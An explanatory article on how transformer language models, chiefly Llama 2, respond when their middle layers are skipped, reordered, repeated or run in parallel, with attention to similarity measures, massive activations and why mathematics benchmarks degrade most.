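# Middle layers of language models as a shared representation, and their role in mathematics and logic

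## How layers pass information along, and how experiments disturb them

A language model is a program that predicts text, one small piece at a time. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that send their input through a stack of layers. The layers of a model have the same design and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, have 32, 40 or 80 layers.

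Since 2024, researchers have been removing or swapping layers in trained language models and then repeating the same tests. Considerable changes to the middle layers do relatively little damage overall. One explanation is that these layers share a representation, meaning a common format for their input and output vectors. Scores on mathematics and multi-step logic fall much more. Reasoning may need the middle layers to run in a particular order, or mathematics scores may fall because the answers are long.

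### From tokens to predictions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model's size. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this term. The vector's value at a given layer and token is a hidden state.

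Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the current token and every earlier one, averages their hidden states using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current token's stream. In a word problem, attention can carry a price from the first sentence to the token where the model uses it in the calculation. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

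Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the whole layer in four lines. Here $h_l$ is the stream as it enters layer $l$, counting from 0:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{FeedForward}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

The layer's contribution is therefore $a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$, and the stream at the top of a model with $L$ layers is the embedding plus all the contributions:

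$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

To make a prediction, the model normalises $h_L$ and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the stack again.

"Norm" is a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. The original transformer normalised after the addition, $\mathrm{Norm}(x + f(x))$, so every layer rescaled the stream itself. In the equations above, each layer normalises only the copy it takes in, $x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$, and the stream remains a plain running sum. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes this "pre-norm" arrangement as the current standard, because the older one makes training unstable. Pre-norm also helps when rearranging layers. If a missing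 layer leaves the stream shorter or longer than usual, the next layer still receives a vector of the usual size.

The residual stream performs no computation of its own. In a standard pre-norm transformer, it is also the only channel between layers, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

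### What the addition makes possible

In a plain network without the addition, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so three layers compute $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. If we remove $f_2$, the third layer receives $f_1(x)$, a kind of vector it never received in training. This vector may have the right size, but there is no reason to expect its contents to match what the third layer learned to process.

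With the addition, three layers compute

$$y_3 = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)) + f_3\big(x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))\big)$$

Taking out $f_2$ leaves $x + f_1(x) + f_3(x + f_1(x))$. The third layer still receives the original input and the first layer's output, and is missing only the second layer's output.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made this argument about image-recognition networks. They wanted to explain why networks that add each layer's input to its output still worked after losing a layer, while a plain network was reduced to guessing. At each layer, information can go through the layer or around it, so three layers give $2^3 = 8$ routes from input to output, and deleting one layer leaves four. A plain network has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it. Moving a layer destroys some routes and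 creates others that training never used. Counting routes this way is more an illustration than a calculation, because the layers are non-linear and the routes do not separate into independent terms.

This does not guarantee that a transformer will still work when disturbed. A layer may have come to depend on exactly what the previous layer adds, in which case it cannot use a stream that lacks that term. Two layers must also use compatible formats for one to work well with the other's output. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, suggested that training with the additions pushes the middle layers towards a shared representation space, and noted that nothing in a network without them encourages one. They proposed testing this by training models without the additions and disturbing those too, but did not run the test.

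### Skipping, moving and repeating layers

In a model with four layers, A, B, C and D, let $h$ be the stream as it leaves A, and let $b$ and $c$ be the contributions that B and C compute from whatever input they receive.

| Intervention | Layers run, in order | Stream that reaches D |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | $h + b(h) + c(h + b(h))$ |
| Skipping B | A, C, D | $h + c(h)$ |
| Interchange of B and C | A, C, B, D | $h + c(h) + b(h + c(h))$ |
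| Replacement of B by C | A, C, C, D | $h + c(h) + c(h + c(h))$ |
| Parallel running of B and C | A, then B and C side by side, then D | $h + \tfrac{1}{2}b(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}c(h)$ |
| Looping B and C | A, B, C, B, C, D | the undisturbed stream after a second pass through B and C |

In most of these experiments the model is frozen, meaning that it isn't trained further, so the layers can't adapt to their new neighbours. Skipping a layer is also called ablation or deletion. Permanently removing layers to make a model smaller or faster is called layer pruning, and engineers often retrain the model a little afterwards.

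Interchanging two layers tests whether their order matters. Both contributions still enter the sum, so the result changes only to the extent that $b$ depends on what C has added, or $c$ on what B has added. If neither depended on the other, the two rows of the table would be equal. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, describes this as testing whether two layers approximately commute, as two numbers do under addition. Replacement tests whether one layer's computation can stand in for another's. It is harsher in one respect, because B's computation is removed and C's happens twice. The terms are easy to confuse, because Garcia writes "swap(i, j)" for replacement, although a swap in ordinary English is an interchange, and Sun and colleagues call the interchange of two neighbouring layers "switching".

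Parallel running removes order more completely than interchange does, because B and C both start from $h$ and neither receives the other's result. The method also averages the two outputs, so each layer's contribution enters the stream at half strength, or at a tenth with ten parallel layers. A poor score could therefore come from the missing order or from the weakened contributions. Looping keeps all of the original computation but runs B and C again on their own output.

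Researchers can disturb longer runs of layers in more ways. Sun and colleagues reversed the middle layers, shuffled them, and replaced all the others with copies of the centre one. They also ran the layers in parallel and fed their averaged output back into the same layers several times.

The middle layers are those between the first few and the last few, but there is no agreed boundary, and the exact cutoffs depend on the study. Relative depth, a layer's index divided by the number of layers, allows a rough comparison between models. For example, layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

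### Measuring the damage

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, such as the hidden states at two layers:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions, here usually the next-token predictions $p$ of the intact model and $q$ of the disturbed one:

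$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the intact and disturbed models assign the same probabilities to the next token, and it grows as the disturbed model gives low probability to tokens to which the intact model gives high probability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a real text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

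The three measures can give conflicting results for the same layer. Garcia warns against treating similar hidden states as proof that two layers do the same job, because different computations can produce similar states.

### The tests

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, measure how the damage affects performance on a task. The most common one in work on mathematics is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. To find the total, a solver halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. The model writes out a solution, but only the final number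 counts towards the score.

MATH500 is much harder. Its problems come from the MATH dataset, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues collected and rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved most of the test problems into the training set to get more training data. The 500 left in the test set, chosen at random, became MATH500. Their answers can be fractions, roots or whole expressions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is one of the contests MATH draws on, and its problems get the top difficulty rating of 5. AIME answers are easy to check because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

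The other benchmarks depend more on knowledge or on judging what is plausible. MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice materials for university and professional exams. ARC consists of multiple-choice questions from school science exams and is unrelated to the visual puzzles of the same name. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible ending to a short description of an everyday situation. In WinoGrande, it chooses which of two things a sentence refers to, as in "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big". In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, which depends on the wider context and not just on the final sentence. Sun and colleagues measure performance on LAMBADA by perplexity. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions, and a program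 compares the model's short written answer with a list of accepted ones.

### Scoring

A multiple-choice question does not require the model to write anything. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator appends each possible answer $y$ to the question $x$ and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

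The option with the highest total counts as the model's choice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes decisions in this procedure that are easy to overlook. Long answers tend to lose because every extra token adds another negative number, so some evaluators divide by length. MMLU normally scores the letters A to D, while the common method for ARC scores the text of each answer. The procedure is still common, and the evaluations in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) use it to compute the log-likelihood of every option.

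In generation scoring, the model writes its answer token by token, and a program searches the text for the final result. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) uses a typical set-up for MATH500. The prompt specifies a fixed closing phrase, and a program extracts whatever follows it, converts equivalent expressions to one form, and compares the result with the correct answer, first as text and then, if the texts differ, as numbers. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that different extraction rules can change accuracy on MATH by up to 5%. A disturbed model that reaches the right answer but omits the closing phrase gets no credit, so a low score can reflect formatting errors as well as arithmetic errors.

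The two methods also differ in how much they expose a disturbed model to its own errors. Scoring four single letters takes one pass through the layers. A solution of 150 tokens takes about 150 passes, and each one builds on tokens the damaged model has already written, so an early error becomes part of the input for every later step. The same benchmark can be scored by different methods, so its name doesn't show which one was used. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores MMLU by the likelihood of the options, by the likelihood of a continuation, and by a written answer.

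Raw accuracies from different benchmarks are awkward to compare, because guessing earns nothing on GSM8K and, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes, 25% on the four options of MMLU. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale. If $s$ is the disturbed model's score, $s_0$ the intact model's and $g$ the score from guessing, then

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{s - g}{s_0 - g}$$

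so that guessing is 0 and the intact model is 1. Suppose a disturbance costs a model 20 points on both tests, taking MMLU from 65% to 45% and GSM8K from 30% to 10%. The rescaled scores are 0.5 and 0.33, and the equal losses turn out to be unequal. Rescaling has its own trap when the intact model was barely better than chance. With an original score of 27% on a four-option test, a single percentage point covers half the scale.

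## Skipping, switching and repeating the middle layers of Llama 2

The idea that middle layers share a representation space comes from *Transformer Layers as Painters*, by Qi Sun, Marc Pickett, Aakash Kumar Nain and Llion Jones, who worked at the AI companies Sakana AI and Emergence AI. They started from the engineering question of whether several layers could merge into one larger layer, which would be plausible only if the layers worked on the same kind of vector. They released the work in 2024 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in April 2025.

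Most of the experiments use Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 202 million weights each. Some also use the 13B and 70B models, with 40 and 80 layers, to check whether the results hold in larger models. Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on BERT-Large, a 24-layer model with 340 million weights. BERT is an encoder, so its attention covers the tokens on both sides of a word. People use it to classify or compare sentences rather than to write text.

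The Llama models stayed frozen throughout, but BERT was trained further because this is part of the standard procedure for GLUE, the set of sentence tasks used to grade it. BERT's layers could adapt to the changed arrangement during this training, so the Llama results are cleaner evidence. To address this, the paper also repeats the BERT tests while training only a small output network on top.

The overall score for Llama 2 is the median of its rescaled scores on ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K, WinoGrande and LAMBADA. The median of five scores is the third highest, so the two lowest can fall sharply without changing it. ARC and GSM8K fell most steeply under most of the changes to the layers, so the median understates the damage to reasoning. The models are also old (Llama 2 dates from 2023 and BERT from 2018), and a newer model could divide the work among its layers differently.

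### Skipping one layer or switching two neighbours

Sun and colleagues skipped each layer of Llama 2 7B in turn and measured the model's performance on LAMBADA. When layer 5 is skipped, for example, layer 6 receives layer 4's output. They also switched each pair of neighbouring layers. If every layer used its own format, both changes should severely impair the model wherever they occur.

Skipping an early layer ruined Llama 2's performance, and the last few layers were sensitive too. Skipping or switching the layers in between did fairly little damage.

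Skipping one layer is a lenient test, however, because it removes only one term from the residual stream. If layer 5 contributes little, the model will still perform well whether or not the layers share a format. Switching layers 5 and 6 is a slightly stricter test, because layer 5 then receives a stream that already contains layer 6's output, which never happened in training.

Other models behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an earlier deletion experiment on a transformer, inspired by Veit and colleagues' work on image networks. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and switched neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights. When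 the changes were made away from the ends of the stack, the models kept 72–95% of their original top next-token predictions. Switching two neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, which Lad and colleagues took as a sign that some of the operations commute.

The first layer was again the exception in every model. Without it, the predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, because it converts token vectors into the form that the later layers use. Switching the last two layers was just as destructive in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

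These results provide little evidence about layers that are far apart. The format could change slightly from each layer to the next, so that neighbouring layers use nearly the same format but layers 5 and 25 have little in common.

### Beginning, middle and ending layers

Sun and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of layers, averaged over their benchmarks. In the resulting matrix, a group of similar layers appears as a block. Llama 2 7B has two beginning layers, a large middle block and two ending layers. Similarity is high throughout the middle block, even between layers near its opposite ends, such as the fourth layer from the bottom and the fourth from the top.

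The grouping is slightly less clear in the 13B model. Layer 0 stands alone, layers 1 to 3 form a group, the middle layers form another, and the final layer or two differ from the rest. The paper combines these into the same three classes of beginning, middle and ending layers, and suggests that each class has its own representation space.

Sun and colleagues then made the same matrices for Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, using 100 passages from LAMBADA. Even the model with 70 million weights has clear boundaries between the groups. The ending group is a single layer at every size. They conclude that the beginning and middle groups grow in proportion to the total number of layers, but they also observe that the beginning group takes up a smaller share of larger models, which does not quite fit. Either way, relative depth is an unreliable guide to where the middle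 starts and stops, because one ending layer is 1/12 of a 12-layer model and 1/36 of a 36-layer one.

The paper's title comes from an analogy in which the middle layers are painters on an assembly line and the residual stream is the canvas they pass along. One painter is good at birds and another at wheels, and each either adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on untouched. Because they all understand paintings in the same vocabulary, a painter can take the canvas from someone further back in the line without disaster. The painters can also change places, although one may then paint the background over part of the foreground. The paper presents the analogy as a tool for thinking, not as a rigorous theory.

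### Why similar hidden states are weak evidence

Sun and colleagues warn that high cosine similarity is only a possible sign of a shared space, and that low similarity is better evidence that two spaces differ. One reason is that each layer adds to a running sum, so the hidden state at layer 20 is the hidden state at layer 10 plus ten layers' contributions. If those contributions are relatively small, the two hidden states will point in nearly the same direction, regardless of how the layers use them.

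Another reason is that all the hidden states may share one large component. For example, two vectors of 4,096 numbers might both have 1,000 in the same position and unrelated values of 1 or −1 everywhere else. Their dot product is about 1,000,000 and each squared length is about 1,004,000, so their cosine similarity is about 0.996, even though the other 4,095 numbers are unrelated.

Real models come closer to this than one might expect. Cosine similarity splits into a sum over the positions $i$ in the two vectors:

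$$\cos(u, v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to the similarity between any two tokens and found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate it. A high average similarity can therefore come from a handful of dimensions and reveal little about the rest.

Llama 2 has an extreme version of the problem. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in its hidden states are thousands of times larger than the others. In the 7B model, the largest is above 2,000, while the median is about 0.2. These large numbers occur only in two fixed positions of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. In the 13B model, they appear at layer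 4. These layers are very close to the borders of the similarity groups.

The hidden state of a token with such a number is similar at almost every depth. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that this hidden state keeps nearly the same direction across the later layers and across different inputs. For these tokens, high similarity shows only that the constant number is still present.

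Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, worked out what this does to the hidden states of a whole text. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with the first. Then the share of the total squared length that lies along a single direction is at least

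$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

If $M$ is 99 times $R$, this share is at least 99%, even when the other tokens have nothing in common with the first. A comparison that pools the raw vectors of a whole text will mostly compare one token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also use the rise and fall of these activations to divide models into early, middle and late phases, with borders at roughly 20% and 85% of the depth. These phases look a lot like the three groups in Llama 2.

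Even so, massive activations did not necessarily produce the blocks in the Llama 2 matrices. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so the first token counts no more than any other in an average over the hundreds of tokens in a long passage. The high similarity of the ordinary tokens would need some other cause, such as rogue dimensions, the running sum or a format that the layers really share.

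Sun and colleagues put more weight on the match between the matrix and the skipping experiment, because the layers that look alike are also the ones that the model can do without. This is a better argument than similarity alone, but the massive activations complicate it too. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set these few activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, the perplexity of Llama 2 7B became infinite and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model depends on these activations being present, but they do not carry information about the text.

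A single early layer can write these massive activations. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation never formed. Skipping the corresponding layer in Llama 2 would probably remove a constant that every later layer relies on. This would produce both a sharp border in the similarity matrix and a collapse in performance, even if the format did not change at that point. The border at the bottom of the middle block is therefore weaker evidence about format than the behaviour of the layers inside the block.

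### Skipping longer stretches

Removing several consecutive layers is a harder test than removing one. Sun and colleagues first removed one layer at the centre of Llama 2 7B, then the central three, then the central five, and so on.

On many of the benchmarks, and in BERT as well, performance declined gradually as the gap grew. The 13B and 70B models followed the same trend. The paper concludes that a transformer can lose at least a few of its middle layers without catastrophic failure, which does not imply that it can lose most of them.

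Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tried removing and shuffling every contiguous stretch of layers in the same 7B model. They measured perplexity on RedPajama, a public collection of training text, where the intact model scores 6.2. Removing more than a few layers raised perplexity significantly, whereas shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it only to 9.1.

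This contrast is evidence against the objection that the middle layers simply do very little, since removing a long stretch of them would then be about as harmless as shuffling it. Sun and colleagues also found on their benchmarks that middle layers in the wrong order are better than none. The layers evidently add something useful even when their input comes from the wrong place, which is hard to explain unless they can use each other's output.

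The pattern also appears in a newer model, though with different borders. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, studied Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They compared the next-token probabilities given by each layer's output, using a symmetric form of KL divergence rather than cosine similarity. Separately, they skipped or repeated every contiguous block of layers and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

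Both methods put a border at layer 6 and another at layer 25. Skipping or repeating a block that straddled layer 6 made accuracy collapse. The layers above 25 resembled each other, and skipping them had little effect on accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, by contrast, the ending group has only two layers, and the model is sensitive to losing them. Westerhoff and colleagues describe the result as correlational, and it covers one model and one benchmark. It supports the existence of distinct groups of layers, but not a fixed method for finding them.

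### Overwriting the middle with copies of the centre layer

If layers can use each other's output, they may all perform much the same computation, each refining the model's prediction a little. Sun and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B by copying the weights of the centre layer, layer 16, over those of the layers around it. They replaced progressively more layers while keeping the total number the same.

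The possibilities lead to different predictions:

| If the middle layers have | Skipping a few should cause | Copies of the centre layer should cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different formats | Severe damage | Severe damage |
| One format and the same job | Mild damage | Little or no damage |
| One format and different jobs | Mild damage | Substantial damage |

The copies did more damage than any other variant in the paper, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. BERT deteriorated too. These results and the mild effect of skipping fit the last row of the table. The authors conclude that the middle layers share a space but perform different functions in it, and have "some degree of uniformity (but not redundancy)".

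Overwriting five layers with copies of the centre layer hurts performance far more than skipping all five. Yet overwriting removes only four of the five computations, because the centre layer still runs in its own place. If the lost computations were the only problem, overwriting should do slightly better than skipping, so the copies must be adding something harmful.

Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of the intact model with those of two altered versions, one that skipped five middle layers and one that replaced them with copies of the centre layer. The version that skipped layers, which ran the remaining 27, had much the same pattern of similarity between hidden states as the intact model. In the version with copies, the hidden states drifted away from each other as the centre layer repeated, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues think repetition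 pushes the hidden states out of the space the layers share. In their analogy, where each layer is a painter, one painter has drawn wheels on the same canvas several times, and the others have never seen a painting like it.

Some arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose that the stream has length 10 before the centre layer, and that the layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2} \approx 10.4$, and the cosine similarity with the old stream is 0.96. If five copies of the layer add the same vector, their contributions add up to length 15, the stream's length becomes about 18, and the similarity falls to 0.55. If five different layers each add a vector of length 3, at right angles to the stream and to one another, their contributions add up to a length of only about 6.7, and the similarity falls to 0.83.

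Normalisation brings the next layer's input back to the usual size, but the repeated component still makes up most of it. In the example, the original content shrinks from 96% of the vector's length to 55%. Later layers also have less influence, because their contributions are added to a longer vector. A real layer would not add exactly the same vector five times, since its output depends on its input. The repeated additions might therefore partly cancel, but the measured drift suggests that they do not cancel enough.

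Drift is also stronger evidence than the original similarity matrix, because low similarity indicates separate spaces more reliably than high similarity indicates a shared one. But the drift accompanies the failure and may not fully explain it. One could test this by repeating the centre layer while shrinking each copy's contribution, so that the stream stays near its usual direction. If performance then rose to the level of the model that skips the middle layers, drift would account for the extra damage from repetition.

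The harm appears to depend on the number of copies. Garcia found that replacing one middle layer of GPT-2 Medium with a copy of another often changed the predictions very little, at least among layers 3 to 12. Two layers can be similar enough for one to replace the other even if a single layer cannot replace a whole series of them.

Calvo González and colleagues tried merging layers in Llama 2 7B by averaging the weights of neighbouring layers. The results were almost the same as when they removed the layers altogether. They suspect that averaging fails because the layers' weights started from different random values. Two layers could do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their weights would then mix unrelated units. Layers can share a format in the residual stream without having matching weights.

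## Changing the order of the layers, and why mathematics falls first

If the middle layers share a format but do different jobs, some may need results that others produce, and would work properly only if they ran after those layers. To test how much order matters, Sun and colleagues reordered the middle layers of Llama 2 7B without removing any. They left the first and last layers in place and widened the reordered stretch outwards from the centre until it covered nearly the whole stack.

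### Backwards and shuffled

In one version, the middle layers ran in reverse. If the reversed layers are 14 to 18, the output of layer 13 goes into layer 18, then through 17, 16, 15 and 14, and then into layer 19. In another version, the middle layers ran in random order, and the researchers averaged the scores from ten shuffles.

Accuracy declined gradually in both versions as the stretch of layers grew, and both gave higher accuracy than skipping the same layers. The paper calls this "graceful degradation", meaning that the model loses accuracy when its layers run out of order but doesn't suddenly collapse.

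The random orders did better than the reversed one. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because reversal is as far as possible from the training order. A stretch of $M$ layers contains $M(M-1)/2$ pairs, so 15 layers give 105. Reversal flips the order of every pair, whereas a random shuffle leaves the earlier layer first in about half of them. On average, only about one of the 15 shuffled layers still comes directly before its normal successor. If the explanation is right, a layer benefits from running at some point after the layers it depends on, even if others run in between.

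### Side by side

Sun and colleagues then removed the order altogether by running the middle layers in parallel and averaging their outputs. With the 15 central layers run this way, Llama 2 7B should take about half as long per token, given enough memory, because those layers no longer have to run one after another.

Running the layers in parallel did less damage than skipping them but more than reversing their order, which the paper calls curious. This may be because averaging the layers' outputs weakens each layer's contribution. Fifteen parallel layers together add no more than one average layer would, whereas every layer in the reversed model contributes at full strength.

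Calvo González and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the outputs instead of averaging them. When they ran layers 17 to 27 of the same model in parallel, perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.2 to 9.3, about as much as when they shuffled a similar stretch of layers. Averaging probably explains much of the gap between the parallel and reversed versions in the earlier study.

They also ran neighbouring layers in parallel, pairing 4 with 5, 6 with 7, and so on up to layer 29. This raised perplexity only to 9.1, although it affected 26 of the 32 layers. Groups of three worked less well. The second layer in a pair misses only what the first would have added, and still receives everything computed by earlier layers.

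In their last variant, Sun and colleagues fed the averaged output back into the same parallel layers, for three passes in total. They reasoned that a layer may need the others' output before it can contribute, just as a painter who specialises in wheels may add nothing until there is a car on the canvas. On the second pass, every layer receives what the others added on the first. Looping improved scores significantly, except when the stretch was only one layer long. In that case the parallel model is the same as the intact one, and looping repeats the centre layer three times.

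Looping also compensates for averaging the layers' outputs. With $M$ layers in parallel, each pass adds only $1/M$ of each layer's contribution, so $M$ passes would add the full contribution if the layers produced the same vectors every time. Sun and colleagues tried between 1 and 28 passes and found that the best number rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, until those layers made up almost the whole model. Both explanations predict this, because averaging over more layers weakens each contribution further, and a longer stretch may contain longer chains of layers that depend on each other.

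However, looping must do more than restore the strength of each layer's contribution. With 15 layers, three parallel passes give each contribution about a fifth of its normal strength, yet they performed better overall than running the layers in a random order, which keeps contributions at full strength.

The table ranks the variants for Llama 2 7B from most to least damaging, by median score.

| Variant | What the middle layers contribute | Order |
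|---|---|---|
| Copies of the centre layer | The centre layer's computation, many times | One layer repeated |
| Skipping | Nothing | None |
| Parallel, averaged | Every computation, at $1/M$ strength | None |
| Reversed | Every computation, at full strength | Every pair backwards |
| Random | Every computation, at full strength | About half the pairs backwards |
| Parallel, three passes | Every computation, at roughly $3/M$ strength | None within a pass, but each pass builds on the last |

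### Mathematics and the other benchmarks

Running layers in parallel gradually lowered scores on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where accuracy fell much faster. Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most of the variants, including skipping layers and reversing their order. Scores on WinoGrande and HellaSwag fell less. Sun and colleagues call these two "semantic" tasks, because a grasp of meaning is enough to solve them, whereas reasoning also needs structure. They compare a semantic task to making a collage and a reasoning task to painting a precise architectural scene. They conclude that mathematics and reasoning depend more on layer order than semantic tasks do, and suggest that some reasoning happens in a set sequence within a single pass through the model.

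The results support this conclusion better for mathematics than for reasoning in general. Nain and Pickett (2024), in *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers*, report that the parallel experiment caused only minor drops "except for math-heavy tasks", but GSM8K is the only mathematical benchmark of the five. The paper classes ARC as abstract reasoning, although its questions come from school science exams and many of them test knowledge. None of the benchmarks tests logic, for example by asking who sits where given a list of rules.

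Another problem is that skipping layers leaves the remaining ones in order. If GSM8K scores also fall most when layers are skipped, performance on that test may simply be more fragile than on the others. Evidence for a specific effect of order would be a wider gap between GSM8K and HellaSwag scores when the layers run in the wrong order than when they all run in the right order but are weakened. The study does not include this comparison.

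Swapping two neighbouring layers, the gentlest change of order, would be a useful way to compare mathematics with other tasks, but Sun and colleagues report it only for LAMBADA, and Lad and colleagues measured next-token predictions, not mathematics. The comparison therefore relies on harsher changes to the model.

### Why a calculation may need a particular order

An invented example shows how order could matter. A shopper buys three pens at $4 each and a notebook for $5. Suppose the stream has one position for a product and another for a total, both starting at 0. Layer B adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the product. Layer C takes the value in the product position, adds 5, and adds the result to the total.

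| Arrangement | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 12 | 17 |
| C, then B | 12 | 5 |
| C alone | 0 | 5 |
| Side by side, outputs added | 12 | 5 |
| Side by side, outputs averaged | 6 | 2.5 |
| Side by side, averaged, three passes | 18 | 16.5 |

When C runs first, the product is correct but is computed too late to be included in the total. The answer is wrong even though both layers have done their usual work in a format that the other can use. Three parallel passes bring the total close to 17 because C now receives a product, but that product is too large. A fourth pass would take the total to 28, so the result depends on the number of passes.

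The order of two layers makes no difference when neither needs the other's result. For example, two layers might score the endings of a HellaSwag story directly from the text. One adds 2 points to the right ending and 1 to a wrong one, and the other adds 1 point to the right ending only. The right ending wins by 3 to 1 in either order. If the two layers' contributions are averaged instead of added, it still wins, by 1.5 to 0.5. A multiple-choice answer depends only on which option scores highest, so it can stay correct when contributions are weakened enough to make an exact sum wrong.

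A real model spreads its calculations over many numbers and layers instead of keeping products and totals in separate positions. The example shows only that the order of layers can still matter when they share a format.

### The clothing problem

Sun and colleagues give one GSM8K problem that the model fails when its three central layers run in parallel and the other 29 run as usual. Mishka buys three pairs of shorts at $16.50, three pairs of pants at $22.50 and three pairs of shoes at $42, and the model must find the total cost.

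| Calculation | Intact model | Parallel model |
|---|---|---|
| Shorts, 16.50 × 3 | 49.50 | 50.50 |
| Pants, 22.50 × 3 | 67.50 | 70.50 |
| Shoes, 42 × 3 | 126 | 142 |
| Sum of the three | 243 | 192.50 |

The intact model gets everything right. The parallel model applies the right operations to the right numbers, but all four results are wrong. Its products add up to 263, but its final answer equals 50.50 + 142, as though it had left out the pants.

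Both answers use the double angle brackets that the GSM8K training solutions put around each calculation. Cobbe and colleagues added these brackets so that a calculator could supply the result. The wrong products show that the model did the arithmetic here without a calculator.

None of the four mistakes is caused by an earlier one. The parallel model starts the first product with a 5 instead of a 4, when its answer contains no wrong numbers yet. The other two products depend only on prices in the question. The sum is wrong even for the numbers the model has just written.

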